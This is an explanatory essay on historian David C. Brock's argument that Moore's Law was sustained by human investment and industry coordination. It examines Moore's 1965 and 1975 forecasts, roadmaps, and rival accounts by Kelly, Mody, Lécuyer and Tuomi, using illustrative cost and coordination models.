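# David C. Brock on Moore's Law as a Social and Economic Prediction

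## Moore's predictions and Brock's histories of them

Moore's Law is the prediction that the number of components on the most economical microchip doubles at a regular interval of one to two years. A microchip, or integrated circuit, is a single piece of silicon that carries many connected electronic components, mostly transistors. Gordon Moore (1929–2023), an American chemist, published the first version of the prediction in 1965, when he directed research at the California chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor. He revised it in 1975, seven years after co-founding Intel. The doubling continued for decades and made computing cheap enough to put almost anywhere. Historians have taken an interest in what kept it going because no law of nature required it to continue.

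David C. Brock is one of those historians, and he answers that people did. In 2006, according to a biographical note from the Science History Institute, he was a senior research fellow at the institute, then called the Chemical Heritage Foundation, and specialised in oral history and the history of semiconductors. He later became director of curatorial affairs at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California.

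Brock edited and contributed to the Chemical Heritage Foundation's *Understanding Moore's Law* (2006). The book came out of a symposium that the foundation held in May 2005 for the prediction's fortieth anniversary, and it includes talks from that meeting and the 1965 article. In Chapter 7, *Moore's Law at 40*, Moore (2006) looks back on the law and says that it "is really about economics", which the 1965 article supports. In 2015, Brock published an essay, "How Moore's Law Came to Be", in the museum's magazine, *Core 2015*, and a biography of Moore that he wrote with Arnold Thackray and Rachel Jones.

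### The cheapest number of components

In the mid-1960s the armed forces bought most integrated circuits, because hardly anyone else could afford them. A circuit on a chip cost more than the same circuit assembled from separate parts. *Electronics*, a trade magazine, asked Moore to forecast the next ten years of the industry, and he used the article to argue that chips would become the cheaper option. Laws (2015), in *Moore's Law@50*, traces the article to an internal Fairchild document that Moore wrote to encourage customers to design the newest chips into their computers. Forty years later, in a public conversation transcribed by Microprocessor Report (2005), Moore confirmed that he had been trying to change the customer's mind. The prediction therefore began as part of a sales argument, though real analysis supported it.

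Brock (2023), in *In Memoriam*, his obituary of Moore, dates the first published pieces of that analysis to 1963 and describes chip manufacture as a kind of chemical printing. Manufacturers print patterns onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer, use chemical processes to form the components of many chips at once, and then cut the wafer into individual chips. Printing a chip with forty components costs about as much as printing one with ten.

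Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, based the forecast on how the cost per component changes with the number of components on a chip. For simple circuits, doubling the number of components nearly halves the cost of each, since the same silicon in the same package holds twice as many. But each added component can also fail, and one failure can ruin the chip. Past a certain point, the yield, meaning the share of manufactured chips that work, drops so fast that the cost per component rises again. The number of components at which this cost is lowest, called the minimum-cost complexity, increases as manufacturing improves.

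Moore drew curves and gave no formula, but a toy model (an illustration only) reproduces their shape. Suppose that a chip costs F to make however many components it has, that it has n of them, and that each works with probability y, independently of the others. The whole chip then works with probability yⁿ, and a working component costs

F / (n yⁿ).

This is lowest where n yⁿ is highest. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives 1/n + ln y = 0, so the best n is −1/ln y. With F at $10, the costs are as follows.

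| Components per chip | Cost of a working component, y = 0.98 | Cost of a working component, y = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.22 | $1.11 |
| 50 | $0.55 | $0.33 |
| 100 | $0.75 | $0.27 |
| 200 | $2.84 | $0.37 |

Raising y from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the best n from about 50 to about 99 and halves the lowest attainable cost. For a maker of ten-component chips, the same improvement cuts costs by only about a tenth. Better manufacturing therefore lowers costs mainly for firms that also put more components on each chip, which links manufacturing progress to growth in complexity. In the model, chips of the best size average about one faulty component each, and only 37 percent of them work. Real chipmakers also had to pay for packaging, testing and design, so these numbers should not be taken literally.

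Moore recalls in the 2006 chapter that critics of integration knew manufacturers made transistors at yields of 10 to 20 percent. Even at 20 percent, they calculated, a circuit with eight transistors would work with probability 0.2 to the eighth power, or fewer than three times in a million. With y = 0.2, the formula above gives a best n of about 0.6, less than a single component, which implies that nobody should integrate anything.

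Moore replied in 1965 that the yield figure was neither fixed nor still relevant. Ordinary integrated circuits already had yields comparable with those of individual transistors, which could not happen if the critics were right to multiply an old transistor yield by itself once per component. (Presumably much of what spoils a wafer spoils neighbouring components together, so their failures are not independent.) Thermodynamics often limits the yield of chemical reactions, but Moore, a physical chemist, knew of no comparable barrier here and thought 100 percent possible in principle. Manufacturers could raise yields as far as was profitable. "Only the engineering effort is needed," he wrote. In the obituary, Brock paraphrases him as saying that enough creative effort, time and money could make the printing process almost arbitrarily better. This step fits Brock's view that people made Moore's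 Law happen, which may be why he dwells on it.

### Five points and a straight line

Moore estimated in 1965 that components were cheapest to make when a chip held 50 of them. He expected that number to rise to about 1,000 by 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much to make, and to 65,000 by 1975. In the toy model, this is a forecast that the failure rate of a single component would fall from one in 50 to one in 65,000 within ten years.

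Moore had little evidence for the trend. He plotted five devices, all from Fairchild, and did not name them in the article. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, identified them from a torn sheet of Moore's notepaper and a 1967 photograph by a colleague, Harry Sello. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives their component counts as 1 in 1959, 7 in 1962, 18 in 1963, 34 in 1964 and 58 in 1965. The 1963 figure is an inference from the height of the point on Moore's graph. It fits a different Fairchild product from the chip in Sello's photograph, which has 33 components. The 1959 device was a single transistor, not an integrated circuit, and the 1965 device was still in Moore's laboratory when he plotted it.

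The points lie close to a line that climbs one step a year on a scale where each step is a doubling. Moore extended six years of data by another ten. Sixteen doublings from one transistor make 65,536, which is where his figure of 65,000 comes from. The Science History Institute's *Moore's Law at 40* (2005) contains a transcript of the 2005 symposium, where he joked that he had picked a rather obscure scale, on which the leap from 60 components to 60,000 was not so easy to notice.

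Moore checked that the result was physically possible. With the tolerances manufacturers already achieved, transistors could be placed two thousandths of an inch apart, or 250,000 to the square inch. The 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch, and wafers were already an inch or more across. He argued that heat would not be prohibitive either, since a flat chip has a cooling surface close to every component.

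Other forecasts of the time had no better basis, and some proved much less accurate. Moore's 2006 chapter describes a panel of semiconductor executives in New York in 1964. Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments expected the industry to produce 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade (a gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation). Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 gates on a single wafer, and C. Lester Hogan of Motorola predicted a finished wafer for $10. If all three were right, the whole industry would need only 3,000 wafers a year and spend $30,000 making them. At the time, Moore thought Haggerty was the perceptive one and Knowles was ridiculous. The industry did reach Knowles's figure, and Hogan's was about right per unit of area after adjusting for inflation, but Haggerty's was far too low because he underestimated how much people would buy.

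Moore's own prediction held up well. He had predicted ten doublings by 1975, and there were nine. He told the 2005 audience that he had never expected any precision. However, the 1965 article made a claim about the cheapest chip, whereas the later graphs show the most complex chips on the market. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) defends the substitution on the grounds that costs rise so steeply beyond the minimum that nobody would build a chip much more complex than the cheapest one. His defense is reasonable, but it makes the famous fit only an indirect test of the economic claim.

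### The revision of 1975

By 1975 Moore had enough data to ask where the growth had come from. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, a paper for an engineering conference, Moore (1975) split the 65,000-fold increase implied by annual doubling since 1959 into factors.

The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, because manufacturers had reduced the density of defects and could make bigger chips without losing too many. The lines and gaps from which engineers built the components had also become finer, from about 25 micrometres in the first integrated circuits to 5, which accounted for a factor of about 32. Together, these changes gave a factor of about 640. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Designers had learned to remove wasted space, such as the strips of silicon that served only to isolate one component from the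 next.

Cleverness of this kind stops helping once a chip has no wasted space, and Moore thought that point was near. The most complex chip on his 1975 graph was a charge-coupled device (CCD), a type of memory that stores bits as packets of electric charge and passes them along a row. Its active areas lay side by side, with no contacts to the components inside the array. Moore thought further cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. He saw no such limit approaching for chip area or for line width, where components were still far larger than the minimum size set by the structure of matter.

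With one of the three sources gone, growth had to slow. Moore estimated that size and fineness had supplied about half of the doublings so far, so he predicted that the count would double every two years instead of every year. HeKnowingly rounded to half. Size and fineness had contributed a factor of 640, or about nine and a third of the sixteen doublings, which is closer to 60 percent, as he admitted in 1995. At that rate, the count would double about every 21 months, the pace that Moore said in 2005 the industry had actually kept after 1975. His unrounded estimate was therefore more accurate than his two-year prediction.

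Moore was wrong about when the slowdown would begin. Intel had a 64-kilobit CCD memory almost ready to announce and was working on a 256-kilobit one. Moore expected these to keep the industry on annual doubling for a few more years, so he predicted that the slower rate would start at the end of the decade. Then engineers found that memory chips were losing bits at random because of alpha particles, a form of radiation, from traces of radioactive material in the packaging. CCDs are especially sensitive to radiation, and Intel never introduced another CCD memory after its first. Growth slowed at once to a doubling every two years, which multiplied the number of components by less than six over five years, whereas annual doubling would have multiplied it by 32. "I knew too much," Moore wrote in the 2006 chapter. His inside knowledge of Intel's plans had led him to override his own calculation.

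Extrapolation could also go plainly wrong. Moore's 1975 paper said that wafers had grown about as fast as chips and would keep growing. A colleague at Intel later pointed out that this trend implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000, when the industry was using wafers of about 12 inches at most. A straight line on Moore's kind of graph was worth extending only when somebody could explain what would keep it straight. Moore tried to do this in 1975, whereas in 1965 he had mostly assumed that the line would continue.

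### How the prediction became a "law"

Moore did not use the phrase "Moore's Law" in either paper, although in 1975 he did write of "the annual doubling law". The name came from Carver Mead, a professor at the California Institute of Technology and a friend of Moore's since the late 1950s. Accounts differ on when Mead coined it. The Sun Journal dates it to the early 1970s, while Laws's history for the museum places it after the 1975 revision. Moore also recalled that the name came after both the article and the speech.

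People soon used the name "Moore's Law" for more than the prediction. Moore complained mildly in 1995 that they applied it to almost anything in the semiconductor industry that made a straight line on the right sort of graph paper. The popular version, in which something doubles every 18 months, comes from Intel's marketing. Dave House, who worked at Intel for 22 years, explained at the 2005 event that doubling the number of transistors every two years had let microprocessor performance double about every 18 months, and customers bought microprocessors for their performance. They then applied the 18-month figure to transistors. Moore told the audience that House deserved the credit for the figure, and House answered that he had always quoted it as a corollary.

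## Brock's case that people made Moore's Law happen

Brock begins his essay in the Computer History Museum's *CORE* (2015) with its conclusion, that Moore's Law is "the product of human imagination". He then separates two things the name usually covers, Moore's argument that microchips could make electronics better and above all cheaper, and his prediction of how fast this would happen. Brock says the argument came first, and Moore added the annual doubling in 1965 to emphasize it.

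### An open-ended process that somebody had to pay for

The argument concerned cost as much as technology. Military customers wanted small, reliable chips that used little power, and they hardly cared about the price. Brock thinks Moore was perhaps the first to see that Fairchild's manufacturing process would also make chips cheap. By 1963, Brock writes, Fairchild could make a simple digital chip for less than the separate components of the same circuit. Moore recalled chips still costing significantly more at about that time. Brock may mean Fairchild's costs and Moore the customer's. The difference matters for Brock's case because, if chips were already cheaper to make, firms had a reason to improve them before anybody published a forecast.

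Brock calls the chemical printing of chips open-ended: "If the investment were made, the technology would advance." No fundamental barrier was in sight, so money spent on finer printing was likely to produce it, and without that money there would have been no advance. Moore's cost curves gave firms a reason to invest. On Brock's account, therefore, people could make a technology double on schedule only if it kept improving in response to effort.

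Brock concluded in the 2006 book that Moore's Law "has not and will not happen of its own accord." Cyrus Mody, a historian then at Rice University, quotes the line in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* He argues that if the world economy broke down or the market for microprocessors disappeared, firms would have too little capital and too little reason to continue. Mody is surely right, but his argument shows only that the trend depended on investment. It doesn't explain why the investment produced a doubling every two years rather than every four.

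In the Computer History Museum essay, Brock makes the stronger claim that the law was the "deliberate human creation" of an unusually regular pace of change. He credits a community of hundreds of thousands of people, at chipmakers and their suppliers of materials, equipment, software and services, who spent many billions of dollars. He argues that as the work grew, they also had to find new ways to organise it. His examples include Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, and a programme on very dense chips run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. He also cites technology roadmaps, shared schedules of technical targets that chipmakers, suppliers and research funders use to plan years ahead.

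The pace was less regular than Brock's summary suggests. He writes that Moore predicted in 1975 a doubling every 18 months, and chips with 16 million transistors by 1985. Moore actually forecast a doubling every year until around 1980 and every two years after that. This makes seven and a half doublings in the decade, or one every 16 months, and a chip with about 12 million components. Brock may have averaged the two rates, but his own figures are inconsistent, because doubling every 18 months would have produced fewer than 7 million. Mody points out that people have repeatedly reformulated the law to keep it accurate. Some of its famous regularity therefore comes from revising the prediction, and the industry should not get credit for that part.

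### The comparison with legislation

According to Mody, Brock likens Moore's Law more to a law passed by the US Congress than to a law of nature. Mody explains, in what he says is a rough paraphrase, that the industry's leading institutions have agreed to maintain Moore's Law because it helps them coordinate. Brock does not use the comparison in the 2015 essay or the 2023 obituary.

Mody explains why they would need such help. Making a chip takes many interdependent steps, so changing one affects the firms that make the tools and materials for it and the firms that supply the steps before and after. All of them have to start work long before the new chips exist. They also can't fully see one another's work, partly because of how Moore ran his companies. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and did little basic research. Intel, especially in its early days,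 left that to companies such as IBM and RCA. The model succeeded and others copied it, so long-range research moved to equipment makers, universities, consortia, governments and foundations.

Suppose a chipmaker is planning a factory for smaller components, and a toolmaker is developing the machine that will print them. Each must decide now whether to be ready in two years or in three. Neither the factory nor the machine earns anything without the other. The profits below are invented.

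| | Toolmaker ready in two years | Toolmaker ready in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker ready in two years | Each gains $60 million | Each loses $60 million |
| Chipmaker ready in three years | Each loses $60 million | Each gains $40 million |

Either date would suit both firms, provided that they choose the same one. But the chipmaker cannot see into the toolmaker's laboratory. Let p be the probability, in the chipmaker's judgement, that the toolmaker will be ready in two years. The chipmaker's expected profit, in millions of dollars, is then

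- 60p − 60(1 − p) = 120p − 60 if it aims for two years, which is positive only when p is above 50 percent;
- 40(1 − p) − 60p = 40 − 100p if it aims for three years, which is positive only when p is below 40 percent.

At 45 percent, both plans lose money on average. The chipmaker does best to build nothing, although the project would have been profitable on either date. The risk of delay grows with the number of suppliers. If a factory needs ten suppliers, each with an independent 90 percent chance of being ready on time, the chance that all ten are ready is only 35 percent.

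A public target can remove the doubt. Once both firms believe that the next process generation (the next step in manufacturing technology, with smaller components) is due in two years, each expects the other to be ready and so has good reason to be ready itself. They don't need a contract or to show each other their plans. The target is a coordinating expectation, a shared belief about the future that lets separate organisations make compatible plans. The comparison with Congress is loosest here, since governments punish people who break statutes, whereas a chipmaker keeps to the schedule because being out of step is expensive.

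A three-year target would have been just as stable, though less profitable. If the machine takes four years to develop, announcing a two-year target will not make it ready in two years.

### Effort, coordination and belief

Writers on Moore's Law often combine three separate claims: that the trend needed human effort, that a shared target coordinated the effort, and that belief in the target caused the pace. An industry can work very hard without a common target. If it has one, the target may reduce the number of idle factories without making progress any faster than the engineers would have managed anyway.

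In everything he has written on the subject, from 2006 to 2023, Brock says that Moore's Law required effort. He also says that it required coordination, and he says this more plainly over time. In the 2015 essay, roadmaps are one of several arrangements that the growing effort required. In the obituary, he describes the roadmap as a mechanism by which the industry and its suppliers worked together to "explicitly maintain Moore's Law". This shift in emphasis is the main change in his view over those seventeen years. He also calls the law a "developmental dynamic in silicon microchips" in the obituary, a more neutral phrase than "deliberate human creation", but he is unlikely to have used an obituary to retract his earlier view.

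Brock says much less about whether belief in the law caused its pace. He comes closest in the Computer History Museum essay, where he describes the law as a social production "inspired by an imagined future" and adds that Moore was certain of his view and acted on it at Intel. That makes belief a motive, but not the reason the doubling took one year or two. The biographer Walter Isaacson goes further in the same issue of the magazine, writing that the prediction became a goal for the industry, which made it "partly self-fulfilling". His first example is a 1964 decision by Robert Noyce, Moore's colleague at Fairchild and later his co-founder at Intel, to sell the simplest chips for less than they cost to make, so that demand would grow and large-scale production would bring the cost down. The example is weak because Moore had not yet published his forecast of annual doubling, so Noyce could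 not have been following it.

Moore gives a better example in the book that Brock edited. Once chipmakers fully recognised that a new process generation arrived every three years, they began introducing one every two years to get ahead of their competitors. If Moore is right about the cause, awareness of the trend did change the pace. But the change made the trend a bad forecast, so this was not a self-fulfilling prophecy in the usual sense.

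Brock himself gives a reason to doubt that belief in Moore's prediction drove the first decade of progress. He finds little evidence that the 1965 article drew much notice, and Digitopoly's *Who is Gordon Moore* reports the same finding from the biography. Yet the number of components on a chip doubled almost every year between 1965 and 1975, faster than it did afterwards. Carver Mead and a few others had taken up Moore's message, and Moore could act on it himself, but most of the industry kept up that pace without paying the prediction much attention.

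### How much anyone chose

The word "deliberate" is awkward here because it suggests that somebody chose the pace, and Mody doubts that even the people in charge had much choice. He argues that chief executives and roadmap managers are largely locked into Moore's Law because they believe that their collaborators and competitors are locked in. Everybody therefore helps to keep the law going while experiencing it as something imposed on them. In the example above, a chipmaker that would prefer to take three years will still aim for two if it expects the toolmaker to do so.

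Competition also pushes chipmakers to keep up with Moore's Law. Moore liked to say that they sell real estate, at a price that had stayed near a billion dollars an acre of silicon for as long as he had been in the business. A firm with an older process fits fewer components on each acre, so each component costs more, and the firm's products also perform worse. Moore called this combination "competitively catastrophic". Executives still decide to invest, but the need to avoid that outcome leaves them little freedom to choose how fast the technology should advance.

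Moore's recollections suggest that whether chipmakers chose the pace of Moore's Law depends on the period. He wrote that the industry did not explicitly analyse the pace at first, but later recognised the pattern and "deliberately tried to continue it". Brock's account of the early years fits this. The chipmakers he describes put more transistors on each chip to cut costs, and the annual doubling followed from that. They chose to invest from the beginning, but chose the pace, if at all, only after adopting it as a goal.

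Brock could reply that statutes also bind people who had no say in them, and nobody calls a statute an accident for that reason. This is a fair answer for the years of the roadmaps, when committees wrote down targets and dates, but the 1960s had no such committee. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020) offers another defense by attributing the intention to Moore himself, describing the law as a tool he designed to sell chips and beat competitors.

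The biography could help to settle how much Moore intended, but it depends heavily on him. Devanathan's review, *Moore's Law* (2016), describes it as an authorised life that draws on numerous interviews and on Moore's notes and personal papers. The Digitopoly reviewer thought that it avoided hagiography but covered Intel's early days much better than the 1990s. The case for calling Moore's Law "deliberate" is strongest in that later decade, when the first national roadmap appeared.

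### How Brock thought it would end

If the trend depended on people paying for it, it could end if they stopped paying. In the Computer History Museum essay, Brock describes two threats to the trend that Moore saw in the 2000s. The first was the size of atoms, since nobody can print a feature smaller than one, and by 2015 some parts of transistors were only tens of atoms thick. The second was expense, which Moore thought was more likely to disrupt the trend. A factory already cost several billion dollars. Brock calls this economic side "in its way the most social part" of what the community had produced.

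Moore noted in 2006 that the price of manufacturing equipment was rising exponentially while the industry's revenue grew more slowly. As an invented example, suppose equipment costs equal 20 percent of revenue and rise 15 percent a year, while revenue rises 7 percent. Equipment's share of revenue would double in just under ten years and reach 100 percent in about 22. Firms would give up long before then, even if their engineers knew how to continue. Moore was fairly relaxed about the engineering. Intel's researchers could see how to make the next four process generations, further ahead than he had ever been able to look.

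Such an ending could be disorderly because firms have to coordinate their investments. A toolmaker that doubts its customers will pay for the next factory has less reason to finish the next machine on time, which gives chipmakers less reason to build. Firms outside the industry had also come to rely on the schedule. In the same issue of the magazine, the journalist Steven Levy recalls that Google launched its email service in 2004 with a gigabyte of free storage per user, 500 times what Microsoft's Hotmail offered, and accepted the cost because it expected the cost to fall. Brock writes that makers and buyers of computers could plan on steady improvement for decades, but that this was changing by 2015. Moore expected the doublings to take longer, but he thought the industry would still improve faster than nearly all others.

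## Rival explanations and the evidence on what set the pace

Hardly anyone disputes that chipmakers had to spend money and effort to keep Moore's Law going. The dispute is about why the effort produced a doubling every year or two, and whether people could have made the pace much faster or slower.

### Growth that comes from making things small

Carver Mead, who named the law, thinks it depends on belief, because people put their energy into what they think is possible. Moore said in 1996 that it had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, quotes both men in *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?*, a 2009 essay in The Technium, and disagrees with them. He also quotes Brock as saying that the industry's roadmap "transformed Moore's law from a prediction to a self-fulfilling prophecy", which is blunter than what Brock wrote in his 2015 essay or his obituary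 of Moore. So Brock thinks that belief affected the trend, at least from the 1990s.

Kelly objects that if belief set the pace for chips, it should work for other technologies too. Solar cells are also made from silicon, and investors would have loved their cost to halve every two years, but when he wrote neither solar cells nor batteries were improving exponentially. He adds that exponential trends often begin before anyone notices them. The density of data on magnetic disks started growing exponentially in 1956, almost a decade before Moore's article. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated how many calculations per second $1,000 had bought since 1900, and found exponential growth across five technologies, from electromechanical machines to microchips.

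Kelly's own explanation is size. His examples of lasting exponential progress all involve working with very small things. Mead calculated in the late 1960s that a chip's efficiency improves with the cube of the reduction in scale, so halving the dimensions makes it about eight times as efficient. The chip also becomes faster and cheaper, with few trade-offs. Making an aircraft larger, by contrast, also increases its energy needs. Kelly's account explains well why chipmakers kept shrinking transistors, but not how often they would do it.

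The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson argues that the economy had little influence either, since computing kept improving through world wars and the Great Depression. Long-run curves like Kurzweil's are weak evidence for this, because they show that growth resumed after each crisis, but a delay of several years would be easy to miss. They plot price-performance, the amount of computation that a dollar buys, over a century. If price-performance doubled every two years and then stalled for four, a dollar would buy a quarter of the computation it would otherwise have bought. On a graph that spans fifteen powers of ten, that shortfall is 4 percent of the height.

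Kelly's solar example is also less convincing now. In the decade after he wrote, solar module prices fell by about 90 percent, while governments subsidised demand and Chinese manufacturers expanded.

Kelly concedes more human influence than his title suggests. From 1956, IBM raised the density of its disks by about 25 percent a year, doubling it every three years, because that rate protected its profit margins. When smaller competitors began improving faster, IBM ordered increases of 60 percent a year, and by the late 1990s density was more than doubling annually. The cost of sending data halved every 79 months before American deregulation in about 1993, and every 12 months once new fibre-optic equipment was in place. Kelly concludes that people have little control over Moore's Law "other than its doubling period". But the doubling period is the main thing in dispute, and he and Brock disagree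 much less about whether people could change it than about whether chips would have improved exponentially in almost any society.

### An economic law, or Intel's tool

In IEEE Spectrum, Mody compares Moore's Law to the laws of supply and demand. These depend partly on physical facts, because some goods are scarcer or harder to make than others. They also depend on habits that nobody chose and on announcements by institutions such as central banks. People sustain such laws yet feel subject to them, like the executives who feel locked in to Moore's Law. Mody borrows the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's description of economics as "an engine, not a camera", which refers to how economists help to create the markets they describe. The comparison is hard to test, though, because some mixture of materials, habits and announcements could account for almost any pace.

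Christophe Lécuyer, a historian who wrote *Makers of the Microchip* (2010) with Brock, argues in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* that Intel could keep up with Moore's Law only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry. They also established the national and international roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation. Lécuyer thinks this helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

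Brock also says that Moore was instrumental in creating the first national roadmap, but he credits Moore's Law to a wide community. Both accounts can be true if one firm benefited most from a schedule that many firms found useful. Lécuyer's account has the advantage of explaining why anyone would promote a forecast. It also implies that Moore's Law had less influence before Intel's campaign and in places the campaign did not reach.

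### Whether there was one law to explain

Ilkka Tuomi argues in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) that the debate rests on a mistake, because Moore's Law "never was valid" and so cannot have driven the industry. Tuomi, then a visiting scientist at a European Commission research centre, tested the popular versions of the law against data on chips and prices.

Tuomi fitted trends to the transistor counts of Intel's microprocessors. The count doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the introduction of the 80386 family, and every 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II. These trends look like a steep slowdown, but he also reports that Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which works out to one doubling every 24 or 25 months, very close to Moore's two years.

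The discrepancy probably comes from which chips Tuomi included. Intel sold many versions of each processor, and a cheaper or mobile version with an old transistor count flattens the trend within its family. Much of the growth came in jumps. In June 1998, Intel introduced a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors, and a couple of months later a version with 19 million, because it had moved extra memory onto the same piece of silicon. Choosing a date for a chip is just as difficult. Buyers could get 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, but Tuomi suggests that 1983 may be the right date for when they were cheapest to make. His data fit the two-year law fairly well over three decades, but they don't support the idea that it held smoothly for every kind of chip.

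Tuomi's evidence on prices is less damaging than he thinks. He compared the common belief that the cost of computing halved every 18 months with quality-adjusted estimates of desktop computer prices. He seems to have calculated the halving times by treating annual price falls as if they were annual rises. The last column gives the halving times that follow from the same falls.

| Period | Annual fall in price | Halving time according to Tuomi | Correct halving time |
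|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1989 | 18 percent | 50 months | 42 months |
| 1989–1994 | 34 percent | 28 months | 20 months |
| 1994–1999 | 41 percent | 24 months | 16 months |

By the late 1990s, then, prices were falling slightly faster than the popular version of Moore's Law required. Tuomi is right that they had not done so earlier and that the measurements are doubtful. Another estimate for 1995 to 2000 is a fall of only 17 percent a year, at which prices halve about every 45 months.

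Tuomi explains the industry's growth differently. He argues that chipmakers kept producing more than existing customers needed, and that new markets kept absorbing the excess: calculators, then larger computers, the IBM personal computer and the internet. Most of those inventions came from outside the semiconductor industry. If he is right, a history covering only chipmakers and their suppliers omits much of what funded the doubling.

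### Before the industry had a target

The doubling between 1959 and 1965 happened before Moore pointed it out, so nobody was trying to keep it going. Something else must have caused it, such as competition, military demand or the savings from putting more components on a chip. But the evidence from this period is thin, because it consists of Moore's five Fairchild devices, and a trend that starts from a single transistor has a lot of room for improvement.

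Progress over the next few years was less regular than the usual graphs show. According to Tuomi, Moore admitted in 1979 that between 1965 and 1968 the industry had failed to make chips as complex as its technology allowed. Packages had too few connecting wires, and engineers struggled to design complex chips that would sell in large numbers. Calculators and memory chips ended this shortfall because both sold in high volumes and were relatively simple to design. This supports Tuomi's emphasis on demand, since the industry could manufacture more complex chips before it had suitable products to make.

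The 1975 forecast did not immediately become a plan either. Moore later said he doubted anybody was planning a business around it, and few American chipmakers seem to have done so even around 1980. The number of components on a chip kept growing anyway. A firm could expect its rivals to bring out bigger chips, and prepare accordingly, without having heard of Moore's Law. The case that his prediction set the pace in its first fifteen years or so is therefore very weak.

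### Four times the memory every three years

Japanese memory makers followed a different rule, under which a new generation of chips was to appear every three years and hold four times as much data as the last. This is equivalent to doubling every 18 months. Over twelve years it multiplies capacity by 256, compared with 64 for doubling every two years. According to Moore, a new process generation came about every three years and doubled the density of components. The other factor of two had to come from larger chips and more compact designs.

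The Japanese case shows that an industry could advance quickly without using Moore's Law. It does not show that expectations were unimportant, because the Japanese rule was also a shared expectation. Japanese firms also had government funding, which covered about 40 percent of the cost of a joint research programme for five large electronics companies between 1976 and 1979.

The results appeared with the 64-kilobit memory chip. American manufacturers tried to get ahead by adopting techniques they would need for the next generation, and most of them ran into delays. Japanese manufacturers improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983, they had about three-quarters of world sales. Without them, the whole generation would probably have come late, and the graph of Moore's Law would have dipped below its trend. Foreign competition and a subsidy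 kept the trend going in this case, and neither required anyone to believe in Moore's prediction.

Even Moore's own company, Intel, left the memory business rather than pay to keep up with the trend. By the mid-1980s, it had developed a one-megabit memory chip and the process for making it. Moore recalled that new factories would have cost about $400 million at a time when nobody was making money from memory, and he called the decision to leave "very easy". Other companies kept making memory chips, so the industry's trend could continue after one of its leaders left.

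### The race to beat the roadmap

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, drew up its first national technology roadmap in 1992, and an international version followed at the end of the decade. Suppliers treated the expected pace as a schedule for their own work. The Technium quotes Raj Gupta, the head of the chemical company Rohm and Haas, as saying that his industry learned from the roadmap what performance its materials needed and by what date.

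The roadmap had formalised a new process generation every three years, but chipmakers then moved to one every two years. Moore attributed this acceleration to awareness of the trend. Because each generation doubled density, the change raised growth in density over a decade from about tenfold to 32-fold. Moore was well placed to know the cause, but he also had a stake in the matter.

Every firm could see from the published schedule what its rivals were likely to achieve, and so what it had to beat. The schedule also gave suppliers a minimum to prepare for, which made starting early less risky. Neither effect required firms to believe that three years was the right interval. The roadmap seems to have affected the pace partly because every firm wanted to be ahead of schedule.

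Other things besides the roadmap changed in the 1990s. Tuomi notes that processor speeds began to rise quickly around 1994 and suggests that more demanding software, and later multimedia, drove the increase. The boom in personal computers gave chipmakers more customers and more money. Progress in hard disks also accelerated in that decade, which Kelly explains by competition and research spending alone. But chipmakers had competed fiercely in the 1980s too, and had kept to the three-year cycle. The roadmap probably contributed to the change, but there is no comparable chip industry without a roadmap, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

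The popular version of the law mattered less than the detailed schedules. Tuomi points out that in 2001 the international roadmap defined Moore's Law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for microprocessors on a doubling every three years. Over a decade, doubling every 18 months gives roughly a hundredfold increase, while doubling every three years gives a tenfold one. Engineers could not have been aiming for both. Transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every two years, which is slower than they should have if the public's belief in 18 months had set the pace.

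A deadline also cannot make difficult equipment work. In 2006, Moore expected chipmakers to need machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light "before too long". Almost every material absorbs this light, so the machines have to use mirrors, and even those absorb much of it. Moore described a system with more than thirty reflections, each preserving only 60 or 70 percent of the light. At 70 percent, thirty reflections leave about 0.002 percent of the light. Chipmakers had strong reasons to want the machines and planned for them for years, but did not use them in volume until about 2019.

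### After the roadmap

The international roadmap ended in 2016, and the engineering society IEEE began a successor with a wider scope. By then Intel was already behind schedule. It had planned to introduce its 10-nanometre process in 2015 but did not produce it in volume until 2019. The company wanted to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area as in its previous process. At one doubling every two years, that is just under three years' progress, so Intel was trying to make up for less frequent new processes with a larger increase in density. The increase proved too large to achieve on time, particularly without extreme ultraviolet machines.

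No company had promoted Moore's Law for longer than Intel or had better reasons to believe in it, so Intel's failure to keep pace is the clearest evidence that belief was not enough. The delay began before the roadmap ended, so the end of the roadmap cannot have caused it either.

Meanwhile, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC moved ahead. TSMC began volume production of its 7-nanometre process in 2018 and its 5-nanometre process in 2020, keeping to the two-year rhythm without the old roadmap. This does not refute Brock's argument about coordination, because by then only three companies were competing to make the most advanced chips. They could deal directly with a few suppliers and large customers, so they had less need for a public schedule. But TSMC's success does suggest that the law's influence on Intel was never what kept the whole industry advancing.

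TSMC's own pace has since slowed. It began volume production of 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2022, about two and a half years after the previous generation, and of 2-nanometre chips at the end of 2025, about three years later. These names no longer refer to the size of any part of the chip. Progress has also become uneven. In the most widely used version of the 3-nanometre process, the logic circuits are smaller than in the 5-nanometre process, but the standard memory cells are not.

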